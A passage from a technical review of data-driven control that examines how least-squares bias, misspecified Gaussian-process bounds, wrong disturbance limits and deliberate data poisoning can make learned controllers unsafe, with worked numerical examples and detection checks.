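Least squares converges to the true a only if the noise averages to zero whatever the present state is. Persistent disturbances violate this condition. Suppose a steady wind pushes on the scalar system, so that each disturbance is ρ times the previous one plus an independent shock. The present state then carries traces of earlier wind, which also predicts the next disturbance. For a stable system recorded without input, the estimate tends to

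(a + ρ)/(1 + aρ)

With a = −0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the fitted coefficient is 0.73. It is positive because the wind is persistent, although the system's own motion changes sign at every step. The controller u = −0.73x then gives the closed loop x⁺ = −1.23x + w, which is unstable, even though the system was stable without control.

Measurement noise has a similar effect. Let the engineer record y = x + v in place of the start state x, where x has mean zero and variance S and the independent sensor noise v has variance R. An independent error in the recorded successor only adds scatter. The error in the start state does not cancel, because it inflates the denominator without adding anything to the numerator on average. The estimate tends to

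aS/(S + R)

For a = 3 and S = R = 1, the estimate of a converges to 1.5. The controller u = −1.5x then leaves x⁺ = 1.5x, so deviations grow by 50 percent a step. More data only narrows the confidence interval around 1.5. The loop is stable only if |a|R/(S + R) is below 1. This always holds when |a| < 1, but for a = 3 the variance of the start states, S, must be more than twice the variance of the sensor noise, R.

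Checking the model on held-out data would not reveal the mistake, because those data come from the same distribution of states as the training data. Given one noisy measurement y of a state with variance S, the best linear prediction of the next state is 1.5y, because on average half of the measured value is noise. Under the controller, however, the deviations grow until the sensor noise is negligible in comparison, and the correct factor is then 3.

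Several corrections exist, and each needs extra information. An engineer who knows R, perhaps from readings of a sensor at rest, can remove the bias by subtracting R from the measured variance of the start states. Two independent measurements of each start state also work, because their errors are uncorrelated. The engineer can also start from more widely spread states. With S = 9, the estimate tends to 2.7, and the loop shrinks deviations to 30 percent of their previous size at each step.

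### Noisy data in Koopman models

Lifting makes measurement noise harder to handle. If a sensor reading is x + v, the dictionary function x² evaluates to x² + 2xv + v². The error, 2xv + v², has a positive average, grows with the state and correlates with the error in x. Hao, Upadhyay and Mou (2024), in *Deep Koopman Learning using the Noisy Data*, note that even simple, uncorrelated sensor noise can become distorted and correlated in this way.

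The exactly liftable system from the second section, whose second equation is x₂⁺ = 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₁², shows the size of the effect. Suppose x₁ and its sensor noise are both normal with variance 1, x₂ is independent and measured exactly, and the dictionary is (1, x₁, x₂, x₁²), which spans an invariant space. With unlimited data, EDMD estimates the coefficient of x₁² as 0.1 instead of 0.4, while the linear coefficient in the first equation only halves, from 0.9 to 0.45. For normal states and noise with variances S and R, the leading coefficient of a polynomial of degree k is multiplied by (S/(S + R))ᵏ, so high-degree dictionaries are affected most. The fit also adds a constant of 0.2 to the second equation, which rules out a proportional error bound.

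Shi and Karydis (2021), in *Enhancement for Robustness of Koopman Operator-based Data-driven Mobile Robotic Systems*, calculate how a small error in each recorded number changes the EDMD matrix, then its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and then the prediction. They use the result to add a correction to an existing controller, and they test the corrected controller on a simulated oscillator and a simulated wheeled robot. The calculation uses only first derivatives, so under independent sensor noise of mean zero the predicted changes average to zero. It therefore does not capture the shrinkage from 3 to 1.5, which is a second-order effect.

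Hao and colleagues assume only that the noise is bounded. They train a neural-network dictionary with added penalties on the size of the observables and of the fitted matrices, and their simulations suggest that the resulting models are accurate enough for control. The penalties affect which dictionary is learned, but the matrices still come from least squares. In the scalar example, with a single observable proportional to x, least squares gives 1.5 whatever the penalty. That is the right answer for the method's stated aim of predicting the true next state from a noisy measurement, but a stability proof needs the dynamics themselves.

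Total least squares, which Hao and colleagues list as an alternative, allows for errors in both the start states and the successors. In the scalar example, it recovers a if both errors have the same variance and there is no disturbance. Lifting generally breaks the equal-variance condition, because the error in x² has a different variance from the error in x.

### Hidden causes in the records

Recorded data can also mislead when the sensors are perfect but the records omit something that influenced the operator. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives an example with one safe and one unsafe state. In the safe state, a hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability. Action 1 always keeps the system safe if the condition is good, but does so only with probability 0.1 if it is bad. The operator who produced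 the records could see the condition and took action 1 only when it was good, so action 1 is safe every time in the records. A controller that cannot see the condition and always takes action 1 stays safe with probability 0.55.

The records also make the more dangerous action look safer. By the same calculation, action 0 is safe 96.7 percent of the time in the records and 95 percent of the time for a controller that always takes it. A controller that relies on the records would choose action 1 instead, which raises the risk per step from 5 to 45 percent. Even a million more records from the same operator would not correct this error.

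Jing and Nakahira also simulated a car whose driver can see how slippery the road is, although the data do not record it. The recorded drivers braked harder when the road was slippery. The car had to keep to a varying speed limit throughout a ten-step episode with probability at least 0.8. A standard safety controller that used the recorded statistics missed this target even though its own safety condition held at every step.

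Their own controller met the target. It permits only actions that do not lower the long-term probability of staying safe, and it needs an unbiased estimate of that probability for each action. The simulation supplied this estimate, so the test is weak evidence of how well one can learn the estimate from records. One way to learn it is to use a mediator, a recorded variable through which the action has its entire effect. Hidden variables may influence the mediator only through the action. Braking force would not qualify, since the road's slipperiness affects it directly. The theory also requires the hidden variable to be independent of the past once the visible state is known, which excludes a road that stays slippery.

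Choosing inputs at random removes the problem, because the recorded actions then don't depend on the hidden condition and the recorded statistics match those the controller will meet. This is another reason to prefer deliberate experiments to logs of normal operation, if the experiments are safe.

### Bounds on the disturbance instead of probabilities

Set-membership methods assume only that no disturbance exceeds a known bound, and they need no probability distribution. They keep every model that could have produced the data within that bound. In the scalar system without input, a record with x = 1 and bound b restricts a to values between x⁺ − b and x⁺ + b. As long as the bound holds, the intersection of these intervals over all the records contains the true a, even if the disturbances are correlated with the state or, as in a steady wind, with each other.

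If the assumed disturbance bound is too small, the set of models consistent with the data can exclude the true system. Suppose a is 1.2 and two records with x = 1 have disturbances of 0.5 and 0.4, so that the successors are 1.7 and 1.6. With the correct bound of 0.5, the surviving interval for a runs from 1.2 to 2.1. With an assumed bound of 0.3, it runs from 1.4 to 1.9, which looks more informative because it is narrower but excludes the true value. The engineer has no warning until a record arrives that leaves no possible value of a, as a third record with a disturbance of −0.4 would. Even then, the software has to test for an empty set, because any controller trivially satisfies a requirement "for every model in the set" when the set is empty.

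Heavy-tailed noise eventually exceeds any fixed bound. If the bound is six standard deviations, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 Student t disturbances exceeds it, and one is enough to exclude the true system. For normally distributed noise, the chance is 2 in a million. Bounds taken from quantiles of past data carry the same risk. If one disturbance in a hundred exceeds the bound, 25 independent records have a 22 percent chance of excluding the true system.

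*Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems whose next state is an unknown linear combination of known nonlinear functions, plus the effect of the input and a disturbance. At each step, the controller computes the feedback that minimizes an upper bound on the cost across all models the data have not ruled out. If the assumptions hold, the state converges to a region around the target, and the size of that region grows with the disturbance bound.

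They also tested wrong bounds on a simulated robot joint with four state variables. Each component of the disturbance stayed within ±0.01, so its squared length was at most 4 × 10⁻⁴. When the design used a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead, the joint oscillated strongly, especially with disturbances both in the data and during operation. If the disturbances were spread evenly over their range, about 97 percent of them exceeded this bound, so the 25 records combined with the bound almost certainly ruled out the true system, yet the design still returned a controller. A bound of 2 × 10⁻³ was safe but worsened performance, because the guaranteed region became so large that the state could start inside it, where the controller stops updating its feedback.

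A controller that keeps learning can make the damage from an oversized disturbance permanent. In *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025), each new record can shrink the set of possible parameters, and the controller must respect its constraints for every parameter that remains. A smaller set allows a narrower safety tube around the planned path. But if one oversized disturbance removes the true parameter, later records cannot restore it because they can only shrink the set, and the tube's guarantee no longer covers the real system.

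The disturbance bound can also be learned instead of guessed. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) starts with a cautious disturbance set and replaces it with a smaller one fitted to observed disturbances, with a probabilistic guarantee of accuracy. The guarantee assumes that disturbances are independent and that their distribution doesn't change, so the method loses the main advantage of the set-membership approach.

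Model error makes any fixed bound doubtful. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) treats the error as part of the disturbance, which then equals

(A − Ā)x + (B − B̄)u + w

where Ā and B̄ are the model's matrices. This total disturbance grows with the state. Because the method deliberately allows occasional constraint violations, the state has no fixed limit, and no bound follows from theory in advance. The simulations use an empirical bound from observed residuals instead. Costs stayed comparable to those with an exact model, but such a bound is an observation about the states visited so far.

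### Guarding against a whole set of distributions

Distributionally robust control treats disturbances as random but does not assume a single distribution for them. The engineer considers every distribution within a set distance of the empirical distribution of the recorded disturbances, and chooses the controller with the lowest expected cost under the worst of these distributions. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distributions within distance ρ of the empirical distribution form a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ.

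Such a ball contains some heavy-tailed distributions. Moving a fraction q of the probability by a distance D requires a radius of √q · D, so with ρ = 0.1 the worst-case distribution can have one disturbance in 10,000 moved by ten units. The method can also cover disturbances that are correlated over time, because each sample can be a whole sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon. The sequences must be independent of one another.

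Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, calculate what this caution costs for a linear system with known matrices. Let β be the largest standard deviation of the recorded disturbances in any direction and s the smallest true one. If the ball contains the true distribution, the robust controller costs at most

1 + 2ρ(2β + ρ)/s²

times as much as the best linear controller for the true distribution. With β = s = 1, a radius of 0.1 allows an excess of 42 percent and a radius of 0.01 allows 4 percent. To keep the excess below 10 percent, ρ must be at most about 0.025.

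The radius must also be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. The usual rule for choosing the radius requires lighter tails than most of the proofs above. Martin and Belgioioso assume that the average of exp(‖ξ‖^γ) is finite for some γ above 2, where ξ collects all the random numbers over the horizon. Bounded noise satisfies this, but even a normal distribution does not. So the controller guards against some heavy-tailed distributions, but the rule does not apply if the true distribution is one of them.

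The rule also demands enormous amounts of data. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) states the standard result. For a radius ρ of at most 1 and m random numbers, with m at least 2, the probability that the ball misses the true distribution is at most

c₁ · exp(−c₂Nρᵐ)

for N independent samples and some constants c₁ and c₂. Halving the radius at the same confidence therefore takes 2ᵐ times as many samples. In Martin and Belgioioso's simulation, a horizon of only five steps with two state variables and one sensor already involves about 15 random numbers, so halving the radius takes over 16,000 times as much data. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) derives a radius that guarantees both a cost limit and a limit on average constraint violation in the worst cases, and warns that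 this radius may be too cautious in practice.

Smaller radii can work well without the guarantee. Martin and Belgioioso simulated normally distributed noise, which violates their assumption, with between 50 and 50,000 samples, far fewer than the theory requires. The cost bound still held in the simulations, often even when the ball did not contain the true distribution. With 50 or 100 samples, a moderate radius lowered the real cost compared with a radius near zero, because it kept the controller from overfitting the sample. With many samples, any increase in the radius raised the cost. An engineer can therefore tune the radius on separate data, but the confidence level in the theorem then no longer applies.

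## What happens to Gaussian-process safety bounds when their assumptions are wrong?

Gaussian-process regression is popular in safe learning because it provides a uniform error bound along with its predictions, but the bound depends on assumptions about the unknown function that are harder to check than assumptions about noise.

### The prediction and its error band

Suppose an engineer wants to learn a function f, such as the part of a drone's dynamics that the physical model leaves out, from N noisy measurements y₁, …, y_N at the points x₁, …, x_N. The engineer first chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how closely the values of f at two points are related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

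k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²))

where the length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which f changes noticeably. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the data points, k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and the data points, and λ the assumed noise variance. The prediction μ and its standard deviation σ are then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

For this kernel, σ is small near the data and close to 1 far from them. The formula for σ contains the locations of the measurements but not the measured values. Many safe-learning methods use the bound

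|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a factor based on a thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ))

Here R is the level of the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian. B is an assumed upper limit on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. The confidence level has little effect on β. In simulations in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021), β rose only from 4.20 to 4.88 when δ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. In contrast, β includes the full value of B.

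The norm measures how irregular f is relative to the kernel. If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, cᵢ), its squared norm is Σ αᵢαⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ), so a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains why fast variation raises the norm. To get the squared norm, one splits f into components by frequency, divides each component's squared size by a number that shrinks as the frequency rises, and adds the results. With the squared-exponential kernel, doubling a ripple's frequency from 2/ℓ to 4/ℓ without changing its height multiplies its norm by about 20.

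The band can be very useful when the limit is correct. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe simulated a mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force, known at first only to lie between −7 and 7. After 100 measurements, a predictive controller that used the learned band could allow a much larger range of planned states and still keep its stability and constraint guarantees with probability at least 0.999. They knew the right value of B because they had generated the force with a norm of 2.

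### A norm limit that is three times too small

Without noise, β reduces to B. If the true norm is 3 and the engineer sets B to 1, the band is a third as wide as the guarantee requires.

For example, let ℓ = 1, and suppose two exact measurements of f, at −1 and 1, both give 0. The prediction is then 0 everywhere, and σ(0) = 0.59. With B = 1, the band at 0 extends from −0.59 to 0.59. But a function of norm 3 can be zero at both points and reach 1.78 at 0. If the system is x⁺ = f(x) + u and the state must stay between −1.5 and 1.5, applying no input at x = 0 looks safe according to the band, but the next state can be 1.78.

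The mistake does not show up in the formula, because σ does not depend on the measured values and the engineer chooses B. Data can show that some values of B are too small. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) note in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that without noise the norm of the prediction μ never exceeds the norm of f. A measured value of 2 would therefore prove that the norm of f is at least 2. In the example, μ has norm 0, so the data do not rule out B = 1.

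The band may still contain f when B is too small, because most functions of norm 3 stay closer to the prediction than the worst-case functions do.

### A fixed function or a random one

Other bounds need no B because they assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process instead of a fixed function with a limited norm. At any single point, f(x) then lies within 2σ(x) of the prediction with probability of about 95 percent. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, extend such statements to a whole region by using a limit on how fast random draws can change. The probability in these bounds is over both the draw of f and the noise. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe prefer the norm assumption for robust control because the engineer has to control one particular system.

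The two assumptions are incompatible for the usual kernels. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that a random draw lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one, so it has no finite norm. If we fit a draw exactly at N points, the squared norm of the fitted function is N on average. The norm is therefore about 10 for 100 points and about 100 for 10,000, and it keeps growing as points are added.

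Lederer and colleagues also object that the norm-based bounds cover a smaller class of functions as the kernel gets smoother. For the squared-exponential kernel, that class contains no polynomials, not even constants. The term 0.1x³ from the first section therefore has an infinite norm on any interval, so no value of B is large enough.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) covers functions that are only close to the class. If f stays within ε of a function with norm at most B, the scaling factor β grows by ε√(N/λ). With ε = 0.01, N = 100 and λ = 0.01, this adds 1 to β. The engineer has to know both ε and B, and for a function outside the class, the B required grows without limit as ε goes to zero.

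### Which kernel errors are harmless

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe asked when the bound still holds if the kernel is wrong. It holds unchanged if every function in the true kernel's space also belongs to the space of the kernel in use, with a norm that is no larger. The spaces of squared-exponential kernels are nested, with shorter length-scales giving larger spaces. Fiedler et al. therefore conclude that underestimating the length-scale is harmless.

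This conclusion needs a correction, because the norm can be larger in the larger space. A bump of height 1 with length-scale 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel but 1.36 under a kernel with length-scale 0.2. In d dimensions, the norm can grow by a factor of up to

(true length-scale / assumed length-scale)^{d/2}

For these two length-scales, the factor is 1.6 in one dimension and 15.6 in six. Underestimating the length-scale is safe if B bounds the norm under the kernel in use, but if B comes from the true kernel, the engineer has to multiply it by this factor.

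Overestimating the length-scale can make the bound fail. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe generated 50 functions and learned each from 10,000 different data sets of 50 noisy measurements. With a true length-scale of 0.5 and an assumed one of 0.2, the band contained the whole function every time. With a true length-scale of 0.2 and an assumed one of 0.5, 2 of the 50 functions left the band more often than δ = 0.1 allows, and 13 did so more often than δ = 0.0001 allows. The factor β was also lower than with the right kernel, 3.88 instead of 4.20 for δ = 0.1. They found no excess violations when they generated the test functions in the usual way, as weighted sums of kernel functions, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

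For kernels whose spaces are not nested, they prove that a wider band is valid. Suppose the true and assumed kernels differ by at most ε for every pair of points, and the norm of f under the true kernel is at most B. The wider band uses a noise variance of λ + Nε in β, adds a correction to σ², and adds a term proportional to the size of the measurements, so it has a positive width even where σ is zero. In the test with the overestimated length-scale, it contained every function in every run, but its average width was about 95. With β = 4.2, the ordinary band is at most 8.4 wide even where there are no data, so the wider band would be of little use to a controller.

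A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel can predict well and still give unreliable uncertainty intervals. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) fits the quadratic part of a two-dimensional system with several kernels. Squared-exponential kernels explained 91 percent of the variance, but their nominal 95 percent intervals contained only about 34 percent of the test points. A Matérn kernel, from a family that allows rougher functions, predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained 74.5 percent. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) corrects the variance when the smoothness is misjudged. Its intervals had the best coverage of the methods compared, but that coverage was still markedly below the nominal level when the mismatch was severe.

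### Why engineering knowledge rarely gives a norm limit

An engineer may know how large a force can get and how quickly it can change, but the force's norm also depends on the kernel. For sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, Wenzel and colleagues list exact norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm. Some express it through the function's frequency content, which helps intuition but requires knowing the function. Others use the function's values at finitely many points, which must be exact and generally give only lower limits on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues know of no non-trivial case in which anyone has derived a numerical upper limit from realistic prior knowledge. Many other kernel methods avoid the problem because they only need f to belong to the space, or to be close to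 it, and never use the value of its norm.

Simple cases are an exception. For the roughest of the three Matérn kernels, with length-scale 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, the squared norm is

½[f(−1)² + f(1)²] + ½∫f(x)²dx + ½∫f′(x)²dx

If the engineer knows that |f| ≤ 1 and |f′| ≤ 2π, this formula gives a valid upper limit of 6.4 on the norm, not far above the norm of sin(2πx), which is 4.5. But in six dimensions, the norm of the corresponding kernel involves derivatives beyond the third, and engineers seldom know anything about those.

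Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, present the problem to control engineers. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still lists finding a reliable norm limit that is not too cautious as an open problem. Assuming a known limit remains common. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) does so while noting that the exact norm is generally unavailable. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, prove that a controller can stay safe without a backup by collecting data whenever its safety condition becomes infeasible. Their proof assumes known norm limits, which determine how cautious the controller is and how much data it may need.

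### Unsafe trials in controller tuning

Safe Bayesian optimisation shows what can happen when a limit is wrong. It tunes a controller's parameters a on the real machine, and the performance f(a) must stay above a safety threshold h in every trial. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm for this, uses the lower edge of the band and a limit on the slope of f to decide which parameters are safe to try. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, every implementation they knew of replaced the proven β with a guess, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

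They tested the consequences on 100 random functions with norm 10, using 10,000 runs of 20 trials each per function. Performance is how far the best point found lies above the threshold, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
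| B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the 1 percent allowed by δ = 0.01. But the guarantee should hold for every function, and for the worst one the rate is 13 times too high. A user who looked only at performance would prefer B = 2.5 to the correct value, because a narrower band makes more parameters look safe. A very cautious limit is no solution, because two thirds of the runs with B = 20 could not start exploring. Tighter bounds would reduce these failures. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds in a safe-control task, where the controller using Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate.

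Assuming a kernel length-scale four times too long also caused unsafe runs, even with the correct value of B. Using a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel barely affected performance as long as the length-scale was right.

### A slope limit instead of a norm limit

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), which replaces the norm limit with two others. The function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no measurement error exceeds E. If a trial at x₀ gives the value y₀, then for every x

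f(x) ≥ f(x₀) − L‖x − x₀‖ ≥ y₀ − E − L‖x − x₀‖

LoSBO allows a new trial at x only if x is in the initial safe set or some earlier trial at x′, with measured value y′, satisfies y′ − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h. Here h is the safety threshold, E bounds the measurement noise, and L bounds how fast the function can change. If a trial at x₀ measures y₀ = 2, and h = 1, E = 0.1 and L = 3, then every point within 0.3 of x₀ is safe. The guarantee holds with certainty if both bounds are correct, and it does not depend on the kernel. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe point to try next, so the user can freely tune β, which scales the width of its confidence intervals.

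In the tests above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and 0.018 percent of its runs could not start. Its final performance was 90.9 percent. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the slope limit L came from evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10 percent. In practice, L has to come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, because any trials on the machine to estimate it would already have to be safe.

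If L is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, just as when B is too small. In the numerical example, a true slope of 6 would allow f to fall to 0.1 at a point that LoSBO classifies as safe. An engineer can at least judge whether a slope of 3 is plausible. The noise limit excludes normally distributed errors as well as heavy-tailed ones. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores well, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases, although they saw none.

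### Estimating the norm from samples

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from noisy data during optimisation, as does the earlier *PACSBO* (2024). At each step, the 2025 algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements up to noise and uses one of the largest norms among them as B. With 130 random functions, the theorem gives 99 percent confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 95 percent.

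The theorem assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. This is hard to justify, because the algorithm generates the random functions with weights from a range the user chooses. A wider range gives larger norms, so the user has to guess the range instead of the norm, and the formal guarantee depends on that guess. The method still improved safety and performance in simulations and worked on a real inverted pendulum.

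Wenzel and colleagues have a better theoretical foundation, but they assume exact measurements at any point they choose. They fit f exactly on finer and finer grids. The norm of the fitted function rises towards the norm of f, and for Matérn and similar kernels they prove how fast the gap closes if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. If h now denotes the fill distance of the grid, the squared norms follow a curve of the form

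c − c′hᵇ

Their first algorithm fits c, c′ and b to the computed values and returns √c. The second aims for an upper bound by using a geometric series to sum the increases that still finer grids would add. For sin(2πx) and the middle of the three Matérn kernels, the true norm is 21.192. The first algorithm returns 21.190 and the second returns 21.288.

In Wenzel and colleagues' table, the second algorithm gives an upper limit in 15 of the 16 cases with a known norm, although they report that it always did. In the exception, it gives 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible, but it shows that the result is an estimate. They call the algorithms partly heuristic, because the theory describes infinitely fine grids. A narrow spike between the grid points can make the true norm much larger without changing any of the data.

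The method also needs dense grids, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two in the tests, so it is practical only in low dimensions. It suits functions that a computer can evaluate without risk. In one example, f is the control law of a predictive controller for a simulated chemical reactor, and the goal is to replace it with a formula that takes less computation. With the estimated norm of 46.0 and 50 data points, the error bound held at every point of a fine test grid. Data for learning unknown dynamics are noisy and usually can't be collected at every point, and Wenzel and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

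### Allowing for unknown length-scales

Engineers usually choose the length-scale that makes the recorded data most probable. With few data, long and short length-scales often fit about equally well, so the chosen value can be much too long, which makes the confidence band too narrow.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, address this under the assumption that f is a random draw. They start from a prior distribution over length-scales, update it with the data, and take a range that contains the true length-scale with high probability. The band uses the σ of the shortest length-scale in the range and multiplies it by a factor that covers all the others:

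γ · (β_max + 2‖y‖/s)

Here β_max is the largest scaling factor that any length-scale in the range requires, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. γ is the square root of the product of the ratios of the longest to the shortest length-scale in each dimension.

This formula is very cautious if taken literally. If the longest length-scale is twice the shortest in each of six dimensions, γ is 8. With 100 measurements of typical size 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the second term in brackets is 200, whereas β_max is usually in the single digits. Capone, Lederer and Hirche therefore allow a smaller second term if the predictions for different length-scales are close, and they note that γ can be smaller for the squared-exponential kernel. In their experiments, the resulting band significantly outperformed an ordinary Gaussian process.

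The approach requires no norm limit and no fixed limits on the length-scale, but it does require a realistic prior distribution. With few data, a prior that gives short length-scales almost no probability can exclude the true length-scale from the range. Capone, Lederer and Hirche see no obvious way to narrow down the length-scale this way when f is a fixed function with a limited norm.

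## How much harm can deliberate tampering with data or disturbances do?

The failures described so far were accidental, but an opponent can also cause them deliberately, either by altering the recorded data before the engineer designs the controller (data poisoning) or by choosing the disturbances while the system runs. Altered data can lead to a controller that destabilises the system. Chosen disturbances don't change the controller, and a good controller can limit their effect if their size is limited.

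### An early experiment

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, tested how much harm small changes to the data can do. Their main target was virtual reference feedback tuning, a method that designs a controller without first fitting a model. The engineer specifies how the closed loop should respond, and least squares finds the controller parameters that best reproduce the recorded inputs from the recorded outputs. The simulated attacker knows the method and the data but not the system, and uses an algorithm to search for the changes, within set limits, that most increase the design error on the original data.

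The test system was a simulated flexible transmission with 512 recorded samples. The attacker's changes were limited to 10 or 20 percent of the size of the input record and to between 1 and 5.7 percent of the size of the output record. With random inputs in the experiment, the largest changes made 88.9 percent of 512 closed loops unstable. Lowering the limit on input changes to 10 percent reduced the share to 75.2 percent. Random changes of 20 percent to the inputs did little harm, so the damage came from how the attacker chose the changes.

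When the experiment used a short pulse as its input, at most 47.1 percent of the loops became unstable. Random inputs normally make data more informative, but here they made the worst attacks more damaging. The attacker maximised the design error rather than instability, so a different objective might have destabilised more loops. When the attacker did not alter the inputs, at most one loop in 512 became unstable at any setting. Russo and Proutiere therefore recommend strict integrity checks on the input records.

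### A change that defeats every stabilising controller

Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that an attacker who alters only the recorded states can make every linear feedback design fail, so protecting the inputs is not enough in general.

The scalar system x⁺ = ax + u shows why. Suppose the altered data make a look like a + δ, and the engineer chooses a controller u = kx. The apparent closed loop multiplies the state by a + δ + k, so any controller that stabilises it satisfies |a + δ + k| < 1. The real loop multiplies the state by

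a + k = (a + δ + k) − δ

The size of this number is greater than |δ| − 1, so if |δ| ≥ 2, the real loop is unstable. The argument does not depend on a or on how the engineer chooses k, so the attacker does not need to know either. With several state variables, the altered data make the matrix A look like A + δI, where I is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue of the real loop then differs from an apparent one by δ, so all of them lie outside the unit circle when |δ| ≥ 2.

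The threshold of 2 is exact, because for any smaller shift δ the controller with k = −a − δ/2 stabilises both loops. It gives the apparent loop a factor of δ/2 and the real loop a factor of −δ/2. The shift of 1.1 in the first section destabilised the controller that cancels the predicted motion, but it would not have destabilised this one.

Digge and colleagues simulated a chemical batch reactor with four state variables, two inputs, 15 samples and δ = −2. The design program found a controller that stabilised the apparent system, but the real state diverged. The same happened with measurement noise of up to 0.05.

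The theorem assumes that the data are noise-free and come from a controllable linear system, that the engineer measures the full state, and that the inputs vary enough to determine the model. It also assumes that the attacker can read the data and rewrite the state record, and that the engineer designs a linear state feedback from the altered data alone and deploys it untested.

### How large the change is and what would expose it

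Digge and colleagues consider the altered data difficult to detect because the data fit a linear system, but that is a weak standard of plausibility. A shift of 2 changes a recorded successor by twice the size of the state before it, whereas the noise in the simulation was at most 0.05. The changes build up if the attacker also keeps consecutive states of one long recording consistent. In the reactor matrix that Digge and colleagues print, the fastest real mode grows by 22 percent a step. In the altered recording, the fastest mode changes sign and grows by 58 percent at every step, so it grows nearly a thousandfold over 15 steps.

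An engineer with even a rough physical model would notice this, because all four eigenvalues of the altered reactor are negative and distinct, which is impossible for a linear system that moves continuously and is sampled at regular intervals. A shift of +2 would avoid this, but then every mode of the reactor would more than double between samples.

The most direct check is a short test run before the engineer switches on the new controller. If the real scalar system starts at x = 1 with no input, the altered model mispredicts the next state by at least 2, which is 40 times the largest noise value in the simulation, so one new transition is enough to reveal the error. The check fails if the attacker also controls the new measurements.

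A second sensor helps if the attacker cannot alter both. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) describes a way to identify compromised sensors while a system is running. The method computes the set of states that the model allows and, for each sensor, the set of states that fit its reading. If the two sets don't overlap, the sensor is compromised. The method always detects attacks above a certain size but may miss smaller ones. It needs a trustworthy model, so it cannot be used to check a model learned from altered data.

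Authenticated storage attaches to each record a cryptographic code that reveals any later change. It offers no protection if the attacker controls the sensor or the computer that creates the code.

These checks work well against a shift of 2 in every direction, but smaller changes can also do harm. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can estimate the closed loop might need much smaller changes, aimed at the directions closest to instability. Russo and Proutiere's experiment supports this suggestion, since changes of a few percent to the outputs and 10 percent to the inputs were often enough.

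### What tests on the data can show

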